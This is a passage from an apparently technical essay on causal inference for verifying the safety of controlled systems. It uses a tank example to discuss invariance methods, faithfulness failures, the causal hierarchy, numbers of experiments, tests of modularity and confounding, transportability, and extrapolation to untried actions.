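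Gu and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of predictors has the same non-zero weights in two environments, even when all the variances and covariances are known exactly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The proof translates any instance of 3SAT, a standard problem about whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, into an instance of this task. A version of the result holds even when the data determine the answer uniquely.

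The result concerns the worst case, so particular problems may be easy. It also concerns only finding a set, and checking a given one takes just two regressions. A safety engineer who knows from the plant's design that load and cooling should determine the temperature can therefore test that set without a search. A failed test refutes the proposed equation for those plants, but a pass doesn't show whether the equation holds under interventions absent from all of them.

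### Anchor regression and invariant risk minimisation

A strictly invariant model loses predictive power. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels on grass or sand. The background matches the animal in 95 per cent of the pictures from one environment and 70 per cent from another, so an invariant classifier ignores it. Ignoring the background is best if the next environment reverses the pattern, but it discards useful information if the background matches the animal more than half the time. They propose a regression that penalises variables that make predictions vary between environments when included. With no penalty it gives the ordinary pooled regression, and with a large penalty it gives the causal one.

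Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, makes a similar compromise. It divides each prediction error into the part that the environment predicts, such as the average error in each plant, and the remainder. It then minimises

(mean square of the remainder) + γ · (mean square of the part that the environment predicts).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and the result approaches the instrumental-variable estimate as γ grows. For linear models, the result has the smallest worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those in the data, with a mean square of up to γ times the observed one. This guarantee might be useful to a verifier because it applies to a specified class of interventions, but it covers only shifts. The three tank plants all have the same averages, so γ makes no difference when the plant is the anchor. Gu and colleagues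 object more generally that such methods avoid the hard search by making assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the idea to neural networks, whose inputs are pixels or words rather than a list of candidate causes. IRM trains a network to transform its inputs into a representation for which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. In practice, developers replace this condition with a penalty on how far the classifier is from optimal in each environment.

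IRM's condition is weaker than ICP's. Patel points out that, for regression, it compares only the average of Y given the representation, whereas ICP compares the whole distribution. In an example that Gu and colleagues take from earlier work, the target Y has variance 1, half from its cause X₁ and half from noise. An effect X₂ equals 0.5Y plus noise of variance 1 in one environment, and 2Y plus the same noise in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₂ is 0.4 · X₂ in both environments, so the effect satisfies IRM's condition just as the cause does. Predicting from X₁ gives a mean squared error of 0.5 in each environment. Predicting from X₂ gives 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, which also averages 0.5, so IRM doesn't favor the cause. ICP would reject the effect because the residual variances differ. In a new environment where X₂ equals −2Y plus noise, the predictor based on X₂ has an error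 of 3.4, worse than the error of 1 from always guessing the mean.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2021 that the problem is general. They analysed a classification model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that varies between environments. With linear representations, if there are no more training environments than varying features, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. With nonlinear representations, they constructed a predictor that acts like the invariant one on almost all the training data and like an ordinarily trained one elsewhere. It nearly satisfies the IRM objective but fails in new environments that differ enough from the training ones, the kind of environment for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM.

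In a 2026 summary of the literature, Patel says that the penalty in invariant risk minimization (IRM) need not capture the intended invariance, and that IRM's gains over ordinary training often can't be reproduced. Newer work, including Patel's and that of Gu and colleagues, applies the invariance principle to named variables, where researchers can state conditions under which it succeeds. For a safety case, training a network with IRM instead of ordinary training adds no guarantee about how it will behave in unseen environments.

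### When somebody reacts to the predictor

The environments above differ for reasons unrelated to the prediction function, but an agent may choose its intervention in response to that function. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, model this case as a game in which a leader publishes a function that predicts Y and a follower then intervenes on some of the predictor variables to suit its own aims. In their example, an insurer bases premiums on a car's safety features and colour, both of which correlate with claims. A customer can lower both the premium and the risk by adding safety features, but choosing a different colour lowers only the premium.

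If the insurer predicts claims from their direct causes alone, customers can lower their premiums only by changing something that affects their risk. When the noise adds to the effect of the causes, the squared error of this prediction stays the same whatever customers do, provided they don't change the mechanism that produces claims.

Kühne and colleagues show that the leader can often do better by using the stable blanket, an invariant set that also includes effects of Y that the follower cannot manipulate. For two common kinds of follower, a predictor based on the stable blanket is never worse than one based on the causes. Suppose a gauge in the tank reads the temperature with an error of variance 1. A monitor that averages the reading with 2D − A has half the error variance of one that uses load and cooling alone. But the monitor should use the gauge only if the controller cannot manipulate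 it. If the controller fixes the gauge at 0 and holds the cooling at −2, the monitor estimates a mean temperature of 1 when the true mean is 2.

These results assume that the leader knows the average of Y for any predictor values the follower may produce. A leader who learns these averages from data knows them only for the predictor values in the data. Kühne and colleagues note that if the follower moves the predictors beyond that range, the leader needs further assumptions about extrapolation, which their paper does not address.

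## Which invariances data can test and which must be assumed

A verifier who relies on a mechanism needs a reason to believe it will stay the same when the agent acts. Invariant causal prediction gives such a reason for the settings that supplied the data, but the agent may act in ways those settings didn't include. Engineers can also experiment on one variable or several at once, which can refute claims that logs alone can't. The table sorts some claims about the tank by the least evidence that could refute them.

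| Least evidence needed | Claim about the tank |
|---|---|
| Logs from one plant | While nobody changes anything, each extra unit of cooling goes with a tank half a degree hotter |
| Logs from several plants | The temperature depends on load and cooling in the same way in all of those plants |
| Experiments on one variable | Setting the cooling with the valve leaves the load as it was |
| Experiments on several variables at once | Opening two normally shut valves together is as harmless as opening each alone |
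| No data at hand | Cooling will work the same way in ten years; a command that nobody has tried will not change the load |

### Graphs that fit the same logs

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables. Suppose load affects cooling and cooling affects temperature, with no other arrows. Then load and temperature are independent among records with the same cooling. The reversed chain, from temperature through cooling to load, implies exactly the same independence, and so does a graph in which cooling causes both load and temperature. No independence test can distinguish these three graphs, however many records it uses.

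The tank's real graph has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it implies no independence. The same is true of the other five graphs made by ordering the variables and drawing every arrow from earlier to later. Because the tank's equations are linear and its noise is normal, all six graphs fit the operators' logs equally well, including those in which the temperature causes the cooling.

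Analysts who search for a causal graph in logs usually assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. The automatic controller breaks this assumption because its extra cooling exactly cancels the heating from the load, leaving load and temperature independent in its logs. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness therefore puts no arrow between them. But load and temperature are dependent among records with the same cooling, as two causes of a common effect typically are, so the algorithm returns the graph load → cooling ← temperature.

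No other graph is Markov equivalent to that one, so the algorithm returns it with no indication of uncertainty. A verifier who believed it would conclude that cooling has no effect on temperature, and that holding the cooling at −2 would therefore leave the temperature as it is in the controller's logs, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4/3. The verifier would then calculate the chance of exceeding 4 degrees as about 0.03 per cent, when it is actually 19 per cent.

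The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if arrow strengths come from a continuous distribution. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, reply that cancellation is very likely in systems that regulate themselves. For example, gene A may act on gene C both directly and through gene B, which compensates and keeps C steady when A is suppressed. They also cite earlier work by Uhler and others on finite samples, which can't distinguish exact cancellations from near ones. Near cancellations take up a large share of the possible models. Controllers such as thermostats are designed to cancel disturbances, so an engineer should expect faithfulness to fail in most plants under automatic control.

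### The causal hierarchy theorem

The rival modeller who left out the load had a model that fitted the tank's logs but was wrong about cooling. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim et al., 2022) proves that every acyclic SCM with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, has a rival model like this. The rival is an SCM over the same variables that has the same distribution when nobody intervenes but gives a different answer to some question about interventions.

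In one example, two fair coins are tossed for each patient, and nobody observes them. In the first model, a patient gets a treatment if coin 1 lands heads and recovers if coin 2 lands heads, so the treatment has no effect. In the second model, a patient gets the treatment if the two coins match. The patient recovers if coin 1 lands heads, or if coin 1 lands tails, coin 2 lands heads and the patient has been treated. This last case never occurs in the records, because doctors do not treat patients whose coins differ. In both models, each combination of treatment and recovery has probability 1/4. But if doctors treated everybody, half of the patients would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

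The theorem also shows that for almost every SCM, some other SCM predicts the same results for all interventions but differs on a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened in a past case. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is an SCM in which X copies a coin and Y always copies X, where experiments on X and Y are enough to answer every counterfactual question.

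Answering a question at one level of Pearl's hierarchy requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. Higher-level knowledge can answer lower-level questions because, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) puts it, passive observation is an intervention that changes nothing. The required knowledge may be an assumption, such as the tank's causal graph, so logs can still help to predict the effects of actions. The reviewer of a safety case should ask which assumption each such prediction relies on.

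The interventional level of Pearl's causal hierarchy covers every intervention, including those that set several variables at once. An engineer who has only intervened on each variable separately therefore knows only part of that level.

### How many experiments a graph takes

If engineers can randomise variables, they can find out which of the Markov equivalent graphs is right. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012, originally 2005) calculated how many experiments this takes by considering each pair of variables in turn.

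- If an experiment randomises one of the pair, it shows whether that variable affects the other. If no effect appears, the arrow might still run the other way.
- If it randomises neither, it shows whether an arrow joins them, but in general not which way it points.
- If it randomises both, it gives no information about the arrow between them, because setting a variable from outside removes the influence of its usual causes.

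In the worst case, every pair of variables needs one experiment that randomises only one of the two, and a second that randomises either only the other or neither. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N variables need N − 1 experiments. If there is no such limit, engineers can split the variables in half and randomise one half, then split each half again and randomise one part of each, and so on. After about log₂(N) rounds, every pair has been separated at least once, and one further experiment that randomises nothing gives each pair its second experiment. For 16 variables this takes 5 experiments, compared with 15 when each randomises one variable. If an experiment can randomise at most 4 variables, it takes 7.

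Two experiments are enough for the tank. Randomising the cooling shows that it affects the temperature. The load is still associated with the temperature but is now independent of the cooling, so the temperature must be a common effect of the two. Randomising the load then shows that the load affects the cooling.

Like Eberhardt and Scheines's counts for eight variables, these counts assume no unmeasured common causes, no cycles and no sampling error. They also assume faithfulness and no selection bias. Eberhardt and colleagues stress that the counts don't include the number of measurements each experiment needs. They conjecture that N experiments on single variables still suffice when hidden common causes are possible.

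Mazaheri and colleagues show how far experiments can replace the faithfulness assumption. They call C a most immediate child of A if the arrow from A to C is the only directed route between them. They assume that intervening on A always changes the distribution of its most immediate children, and that this remains true while other interventions hold some variables fixed. This still allows effects along different routes to cancel, because holding one route fixed exposes the effect along the other.

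The method recovers the graph of the tank under the automatic controller. Changing the load changes the cooling but not the temperature, and changing the cooling changes the temperature. The graph therefore has arrows from load to cooling and from cooling to temperature, and it may also have a direct arrow from load to temperature. The engineers test this by holding the cooling fixed and changing the load. The temperature rises by two degrees per unit of load, so the direct arrow exists.

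The weaker assumption requires more experiments. For 20 variables, the method needs up to 20 single-variable interventions and up to 190 more, some of which may have to fix as many as 19 variables at once. If engineers can intervene on only one variable at a time, they can't distinguish a chain A → B → C from the same chain with an extra arrow A → C. To tell them apart, they would need to test for independence in the logs or run an experiment that fixes both A and B.

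In simulations with 30 random graphs of 10 variables and about 25 arrows each, the unrestricted method made about 4 errors per graph when interventions were very strong. When effects along different routes cancelled each other, methods that rely on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the structure. The new method had no advantage when interventions were weak. It still assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that hard interventions are possible.

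### Two valves that each pass their test

A plant has two valves, A and B, which are normally shut. A and B are 0 when shut and 1 when open, and H is 1 if a hazard occurs. Two engineers propose different models.

- Safe model: A = 0, B = 0, H = 0.
- Linked model: A = 0, B = 0, H = A · B.

The hazard never occurs in the safe model, but in the linked model it occurs when both valves are open, as it might if the valves released two chemicals that react.

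| Test | H in the safe model | H in the linked model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the plant, both valves shut | 0 | 0 |
| Open A, leave B alone | 0 | 0 |
| Open B, leave A alone | 0 | 0 |
| Open both | 0 | 1 |

The models agree on all passive data and on every test of one valve, so no number of such observations can distinguish them. A model can therefore pass every single-variable test and still be wrong about the joint action. Both models are also modular, since opening a valve changes no other mechanism in either of them. The engineers do not know how the mechanism for H responds to a combination of inputs that has never occurred.

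The linked model also violates the weak assumption of Mazaheri and colleagues. The arrow from A to H is the only route between them, yet opening A alone doesn't change H. Because the assumption excludes this kind of system, an engineer can't use the assumption to justify skipping the joint test.

The argument depends on the valves being shut whenever nobody intervenes. If B were open one hour in ten, opening A alone at random times would cause the hazard in about a tenth of the trials. Natural variation in one variable can therefore make an experiment on another a joint test of both. Plants with strict operating procedures have little natural variation, so their records contain few joint tests.

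With 20 valves there are 20 tests of one valve, 190 tests of two, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations in all, including all valves shut. At one combination a minute, trying them all would take about two years. The proof extends to any untried combination, because there is always a model in which the hazard occurs at that combination and nowhere else, and this model fits every test so far. Only knowledge of the plant, such as a piping diagram that shows which valves feed the same vessel, can rule it out without that test.

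A modest assumption can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the engineers know that any hazard occurs whenever a particular pair of valves is open, whatever the state of the others. In each test, they could then toss a coin for each of the 20 valves to decide whether to open it. A given pair is open together in about a quarter of such tests, and after 40 tests the chance that at least one of the 190 pairs has never been open together is at most 0.2 per cent. But if a hazard needs ten particular valves to be open, 40 tests have only about a 4 per cent chance of finding it. The tests must also take place where a hazard does no harm, usually in a simulator. The engineers then need separate evidence for the simulator's equations.

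An agent that controls all the valves is more likely than operators following a manual to reach an untried combination of commands. A certificate based on testing each command separately would not cover that combination.

### Tests that can refute modularity

Data can refute some assumptions that they can never prove. The direct test of modularity is to change one mechanism and check whether the others stay the same. For the tank, the engineers state in advance that a new valve setting will change only the cooling mechanism. They record the load, cooling and temperature before and after the change, then check whether the distribution of the load has changed, and whether the weights in the regression of temperature on load and cooling have changed. The average load will shift if the valve drives a pump that also cools the upstream process, and the weights will shift if the change disturbs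 the pipes.

The logs must include every common cause of cooling and temperature. If they omitted the load, for example, the test would show a failure of modularity whenever the operators' rule changed. The test also covers only the interventions the engineers carried out.

The test also needs enough data. Suppose a blockage halves the effect of cooling, and the engineers have 100 records from before it and 100 from after, with the operators varying the cooling as much as they usually do. The standard error of the difference between the two estimated effects is about 0.24, and the true difference is 0.5, so a test at the 5 per cent level would miss the blockage almost half of the time. With 400 records from each period, it would miss it about 2 per cent of the time. A verifier should therefore use the confidence interval for each weight, which shows how large an undetected change could be,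 as well as the test result.

Some methods assume modularity instead of testing it. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) fits a causal model to answers from the World Values Survey, with countries as environments. The model infers hidden concepts that resemble economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, with arrows from the first two to the third. It assumes that each country differs from a shared causal model only by interventions on an unknown subset of mechanisms. The method treats any mechanism that differs between countries as a target of intervention, so it cannot detect a failure of modularity, whatever the data. This may be a sensible way to summarise a survey, but the fitted model is not evidence that the mechanisms can change separately.

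### Tests that can refute the absence of confounding

The simplest test for a hidden confounder is to compare logs with an experiment. If the tank's logs are free of confounding, their slope of +0.5 should match the slope when operators set the cooling at random. The experiment gives −1, so the logs are confounded. This test requires an experiment on the same tank under the same conditions, since otherwise a difference in tank or conditions could explain the difference in slopes.

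Without an experiment, analysts can compare several sites. If the treatment has the same effect everywhere and the logs contain all common causes, the outcome should depend on the treatment and the logged variables in the same way at every site. The three tank plants fail this test when the load is not logged, because the slope of temperature on cooling differs between them. But they would also fail if the load were logged and one plant had blocked pipes, so a failure does not show whether the cause is confounding or a real difference between sites.

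In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) propose a two-stage test that allows real differences between sites. It relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which here means that how people choose treatments at a site carries no information about how treatments work there.

1. At each site, fit one regression that predicts the treatment from the logged variables, and another that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the logged variables.
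2. Check whether the weights of the two regressions vary together across sites, more than they would by chance.

A hidden confounder can link the weights because it affects both regressions. Suppose several plants have identical tanks and operators but different average loads, which are not logged. A plant whose average load is m has average cooling m. Regressing its temperature on its cooling gives the usual slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.5m, so the intercept of each plant's temperature equation is always half its average cooling. If the logs include the load, the intercept is zero in every plant and the link disappears.

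Karlsson and Krijthe prove that the two sets of weights are independent if four conditions hold:

- there are no unmeasured confounders;
- the treatment is well defined and every kind of individual may receive it;
- the regressions have the right form;
- the true mechanisms vary independently across sites.

When the test rejects independence, at least one of the conditions that together imply independence is false, but the test doesn't determine which. In a linear model with normal noise, a hidden confounder provably produces a dependence if the treatment rule or the confounder's mean varies across sites. If neither varies, the test may not detect the confounder.

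In Karlsson and Krijthe's simulations, the new test detected confounding more often than an earlier test based on the same principle. The test that assumes equal effects at all sites did best when there were few sites, but it gave false alarms when the effects differed. The new test gave too many false alarms when the regressions were too simple, for instance when a straight line was fitted to a quadratic relation. More flexible regressions fixed this but made confounding harder to detect. Karlsson and Krijthe also used covariates from records of American twin births between 1989 and 1991, with the state of birth as the site and a simulated treatment and outcome. On these data, the new test was better than both other tests at detecting missing confounders, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent when all five confounders were included.

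The independent-variation condition often fails in engineered systems, because a controller fitted to its plant carries information about that plant. If engineers tune a controller, or train an AI system, separately at each site, the test can indicate a failure even when there are no hidden variables. The test therefore suits records of human decisions better than records of optimised controllers.

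When no test is possible, the analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to find out how much a hidden confounder would matter. Suppose the analyst knows that the expected load rises by 0.75 for each unit of logged cooling, but not how strongly the load heats the tank. If each unit of load heats it by h degrees, the true effect of cooling is 0.5 − 0.75h. The logs can't supply a range for h, so it has to come from engineering knowledge. If an engineer can justify a range of 0 to 3, the effect is between −1.75 and +0.5 degrees per unit, and a verifier can check the specification against that whole range.

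### Stating which mechanisms may differ between sites

A company may have experimental results from one plant and want to certify a controller for another. The theory of transportability, which Pearl and Bareinboim developed in the 2010s, lets the analyst state the assumptions this requires. The analyst draws the causal graph and marks every mechanism that may differ between the two sites. An unmarked mechanism is assumed to be the same at both. The analyst can then use the theory to work out whether the available data determine the effect at the new site, and by what formula.

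For the tank, suppose the engineers have measured the effect of cooling at each load in the first plant, and they want the effect in the third, where the load varies twice as widely. They mark the load and leave the temperature equation unmarked. With an asterisk for the new site, the formula is

P*(t | do(a)) = Σ_d P(t | do(a), d) · P*(d),

with an integral in place of the sum when the load is continuous. The first factor comes from the first plant and the second from the load records of the third. Holding the cooling at −2 in the third plant then gives the temperature a mean of 2 and a variance of 17, so the chance of exceeding 4 degrees is about 31 per cent. Copying the first plant's figure of 19 per cent would understate the risk.

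If the engineers also mark the temperature equation because the third plant has older pipes, they cannot determine the effect from data on the first plant, however much they have. They also need to measure temperature in the third. Marking a mechanism is therefore safe but requires more measurements, which gives an analyst under pressure to finish a reason to leave it unmarked.

Data that don't determine a risk may still limit its range. Suppose that under a proposed setting a tank overheats 5 per cent of the time at low load and 40 per cent of the time at high load, and nobody knows how often the load is high at the new site. If the tank itself is the same, the risk there is between 5 and 40 per cent, and a verifier would use the upper figure. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* uses bounds of this kind to help a learning agent discard actions that cannot be the best at the new site and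 explore the rest. The method also allows for variables that the agent can't manipulate there. Its guarantee on the agent's learning holds only if the bounds are valid.

Logs from both sites can test whether an unmarked mechanism is the same at each, if they contain all its inputs. A site that has not yet opened has no logs, so the claim that its mechanisms will match remains an assumption.

### Physical devices with known causes

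Real data sets with a known causal structure are rare, so researchers usually test their methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions by construction. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two devices that produce real data with a known causal structure. The wind tunnel has two fans, a hatch and several barometers, and a computer can set 21 of its 32 variables. The light tunnel has a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and light sensors, and the computer can set 32 of its 41 variables. The computer runs experiments without supervision and can collect millions of measurements a day.

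Gamella and colleagues used physics and experiments to draw a causal graph for each device, then checked it with further randomised experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X changes later measurements of Y. They do not claim that a missing arrow means no effect, because the effect may be too weak for their experiments to detect. Unmeasured influences, such as the air pressure outside, also affect all the barometers at once. If researchers can't rule out an effect in a small box they built themselves, a verifier should not treat a missing arrow in a model of a factory as proof that there is no effect.

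They then tried three methods for recovering the graph. Two used data from the light tunnel, one with passive data and the other with data from interventions whose targets were not given. Both found the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors but had trouble with the nonlinear effect of the polarisers and with weak effects that appear only in dim light. The third method used measurements over time from the wind tunnel and did about as well as random guessing, although the data were of the kind it was designed for.

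The devices gave better support for invariance. Gamella and colleagues predicted one light sensor's reading using linear regressions with increasing numbers of predictors, then tested them while the computer changed the brightness, the polarisers and the sensor settings. The regression that used only the direct causes, the three colour settings, had the most stable error. Regressions with extra variables were more accurate on the training data but less accurate when an intervention reached one of those variables. Modularity predicts this pattern, and nobody had programmed it into the data. In another task, a neural network that inferred the hatch's position from a pressure curve failed after a small change to a barometer's settings.

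Later work was less encouraging for methods that must discover the variables from raw data such as images. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella et al., 2025) found that most of the methods tested failed even on a simple synthetic version of the task. Some also relied on assumptions about how the hidden variables produce the raw data, and those assumptions did not hold in the real system.

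### Gene networks

Biologists can intervene on thousands of genes, so cells allow far larger tests than the chambers. *CausalBench* (2022) uses more than 400,000 interventional samples to test methods that infer which genes regulate which others from measurements of single cells. Nobody knows the true network, so the benchmark uses the interventions for scoring. A method does well if the links it reports correspond to strong effects when biologists disturb a gene, and if it omits few real links.

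Methods that used data from interventions did no better than methods that used only passive data, and methods based on causal theory did no better than methods without that basis. Results on synthetic data had been different. The causal hierarchy theorem proves that interventions carry information that passive data lack, but it compares complete distributions, and a real method has to work from noisy and incomplete samples. These results are a reason not to trust a learned world model merely because its training data included interventions. In 2023, Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues organised a contest on the same problem, described in *The CausalBench challenge*.

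Real data on combinations of interventions are scarce. Mazaheri and colleagues tested their method only on simulations because they lacked real data sets with large-scale interventions. The causal chambers could supply such data, because their users can set every controllable variable at once, in any combination.

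## Novel actions: new values, new combinations, new targets and new routes of effect

Engineers can test a causal model only against actions that somebody has carried out. An agent may choose an action that nobody has tried, and the model then has to predict its effect from records of other actions. An action can be novel in four ways, and engineers need a different argument for relying on the prediction in each case.

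| What is new | Example at the tank |
|---|---|
| The value | The controller sets the cooling to 8, although the logs hardly go above 4 |
| The combination | The controller opens two valves together that operators have only opened singly |
| The target | The controller cuts the load, which nobody has ever set from outside |
| The route of effect | The controller's own computer, running hard, warms the room where the tank stands |

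### An unfamiliar curve and a burst pipe

Suppose a controller sets the cooling to 8 at two plants, and both tanks end up hotter than the temperature equation predicts. At the Northern plant, the coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat, so cooling above 4 has no further effect. The tank works as it did before, but the equation was wrong about settings the engineers had never observed. At the Southern plant, the pressure bursts a pipe. From then on, each unit of cooling lowers the temperature by only half a degree, even at ordinary settings.

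Modularity holds at the Northern plant because setting the cooling changed no other mechanism. It fails at the Southern plant, where setting the cooling also changed the mechanism for temperature. An engineer can often tell the two failures apart by returning the cooling to its usual range and checking whether the old equation fits again. This check can mislead when a disturbance lasts only as long as the act, as when a pump draws power away from a fan only while it runs hard.

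The distinction also depends on which variables the model contains. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a door that opens when pushed, unless it is locked. An observer who does not know about the lock would think the mechanism changes from one push to the next. Once the model includes the lock as a variable, a single fixed mechanism covers both cases, just as adding the geometry made the carburettor's model modular. Likewise, if an engineer adds the pipe's condition to the tank's model, the burst becomes an ordinary effect of do(A = 8).

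This helps only an engineer who knows that the pipe can burst. Zhao and colleagues designed an agent to find such conditions itself. It learns several causal graphs and a rule that assigns each observed state to one of them, and it is rewarded for exploring states where it is unsure which arrows exist. In a simulated chemistry task, the agent was 50 to 63 per cent accurate on unfamiliar states, compared with 48 to 58 per cent for the best rival, but the gap was smaller than the spread between runs. The rule relies on the observations, so it would miss a lock that does not affect them. At a real plant, an agent exploring in this way could also raise the cooling until something breaks.

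### New values

Let the cooling really saturate at 4, as at the Northern plant, so that the temperature equation is

T = 2D − min(A, 4) + N_T.

In the operators' logs, about 3 records in 10,000 have a cooling above 4, and they exceed 4 by only 0.3 on average. The old equation, T = 2D − A + N_T, is therefore off by about 0.3 degrees on these records, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An engineer who examined only the 27 or so such records in a log of 100,000 would still miss the error about two times in three. A million records would probably reveal it, but the highest cooling among them would be between 5 and 6, so they would provide little evidence about a setting of 8.

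The old equation predicts that do(A = 8) lowers the mean temperature by 8 degrees, but the actual drop is 4 degrees. A verifier who trusts the old equation may therefore certify plans that overheat the tank, even though the equation passed its tests on the logs. Collecting more logs is impractical because operators following their usual habits would take the cooling above 8 about once in 470 billion records, or once in 15,000 years at one record per second.

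Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out what an analyst must assume to predict outside the data. They consider an outcome Y = f(X) + noise, and interventions that change X but leave the equation for Y unchanged. Suppose the analyst knows f exactly at every value of X in the data, but knows only that f is continuous elsewhere. Then for any prediction rule and any chosen amount, some model fits the data perfectly but makes the rule's worst-case squared error exceed the best achievable by at least that amount, because a continuous function can take arbitrarily large or small values outside the data. Knowing the direct causes of Y does not help, because the analyst still does not know how Y responds to them at new values.

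Prediction becomes possible if the values of f inside the data determine its values outside, for instance if f is a polynomial of known degree, or if f is smooth and continues in a straight line beyond the data. Such an assumption gives a unique answer, which may still be wrong. If the tank's logs ended at a cooling of 3.5, the straight-line assumption would give a fall of 8 degrees for do(A = 8).

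A weaker assumption gives a range of predictions instead of a single one. Suppose the slope of f is at most K in absolute value, and the new value lies at distance δ from the nearest value in the data. Two curves that meet this bound and agree at that nearest value can move apart by at most 2K per unit of distance, so their predictions differ by at most 2Kδ. Christiansen and colleagues show that the extra worst-case squared error is at most 4K²δ² when the interventions cut every link between X and the hidden causes of Y.

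For the tank, let K = 1 for the effect of cooling, and suppose the engineers trust the logs up to A = 4. Setting the cooling to 8 then lowers the mean temperature by between 0 and 8 degrees. If the engineers can also rule out that extra cooling heats the tank, the range narrows to between 4 and 8 degrees. A verifier who plans for the worst case would use 4, which is the true figure. K has to come from knowledge of the coolant, since the logs do not contain it. Engineers can also avoid needing K by fitting a mechanical stop that keeps the cooling below 3.

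Agents often act upstream of the variable that matters, for instance by changing a pump's voltage to change the cooling. The step from voltage to cooling then requires a separate extrapolation. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this step alone can prevent prediction, even if the analyst knows that Y depends linearly on X. If a hidden cause affects both X and Y, and the upstream action goes beyond its recorded range, any prediction rule other than f can be arbitrarily bad. A similar problem arises when the action is a choice among categories, such as brands of coolant, and one of them never occurred in the data.

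Their positive results also restrict how an intervention may use hidden causes. In one of their examples, the intervention sets X in proportion to a hidden variable H. The data determine how strongly H affected X and Y before the intervention, but not the scale of H, so they do not determine what happens when H affects X in a new way. An agent could intervene this way if it had a sensor for H that the operators never had.

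In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023) study a setting in which an action shifts an intermediate state, and that state determines the outcome. They prove that a regression of the outcome on the action cannot predict the effects of actions outside the recorded range, even if the analyst chose the recorded actions at random. Those effects can be predicted if the data also include the intermediate state.

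Suppose engineers set a pump at random between 0 and 2. The coolant flow is the pump setting plus a fluctuation V in the supply pressure, with mean 0 and variance 4. Each unit of flow cools the tank by one degree up to a flow of 4, and extra flow beyond that has no effect. A plot of temperature against pump setting looks almost straight, and extending the line to a setting of 6 predicts a fall of about 5.6 degrees, which is too large. A plot of temperature against flow shows that the cooling levels off, because high pressure pushed the flow above 4 in about 7 per cent of the records. To predict the effect of a setting of 6, the engineers add 6 to each recorded V to get the flow, read the cooling from the second plot, and average the results. This gives the correct fall of 3.8 degrees.

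In symbols, let ℓ be the function from state to outcome and M the effect of the action on the state. Then

mean of Y after do(A = a) = mean of ℓ(M·a + V).

The theorem requires the action to shift the state linearly and the fluctuation V to be independent of the action and able to take any value. If the supply pressure had been steady, the flow would never have exceeded 2, and the engineers would have seen no sign of the saturation. The method also still extrapolates, but in the step from setting to flow. If the pump stalls at a setting of 5, the prediction for 6 is wrong, and experiments at settings between 0 and 2 do not reveal the error.

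Saengkyongam and colleagues extend the result to states that are not measured directly, such as those visible only in camera images. A neural network learns to reconstruct the state, with the constraint that the reconstructed state must respond linearly to the action. The predictions remain valid even if the reconstruction stretches, shifts or mixes the true state variables. In simulations with 10,000 records, they trained the method on actions between −1 and 1 and tested it on actions between −3 and −1. Its errors were far smaller than those of a network that predicted the outcome from the action alone, though the simulated systems were built to satisfy the method's assumptions.

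### New combinations

Two valves can each pass their test and still cause a hazard together, so predicting the effect of an untried combination requires an assumption about which actions interact. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) shows how much can be predicted under such assumptions. It describes each experiment by the positions of a set of switches, which may stand for drugs, gene knockouts or valves, and assumes that the probability of an outcome x is proportional to a product of factors, each of which depends on only some of the switches.

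Suppose there are three switches, and that switches 1 and 3 never appear in the same factor:

P(x; s₁, s₂, s₃) ∝ f₁(x; s₁, s₂) · f₂(x; s₂, s₃).

Nobody has turned on all three at once. The analyst can still work out what would happen from three other experiments:

P(x; 1, 1, 1) ∝ P(x; 1, 1, 0) · P(x; 0, 1, 1) / P(x; 0, 1, 0).

Writing each probability as a product of factors shows why. The terms f₁(x; 0, 1) and f₂(x; 1, 0) appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and leave f₁(x; 1, 1) · f₂(x; 1, 1).

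Suppose the probability of a hazard is 1 per cent with only switch 2 on, 5 per cent with switches 1 and 2 on, and 10 per cent with switches 2 and 3 on. The corresponding odds are 1/99, 1/19 and 1/9. If switches 1 and 3 do not interact in their effect on the odds, the odds with all three on are (1/19) · (1/9) · 99 = 11/19, which is a probability of about 37 per cent. If they do not interact in their effect on the probability, adding the two increases to the original 1 per cent gives 14 per cent. An engineer who claims that two actions do not interact therefore has to say on what scale.

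Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues prove that the analyst can predict every untried setting under these conditions:

- the factors overlap in a suitably simple pattern, such as a chain;
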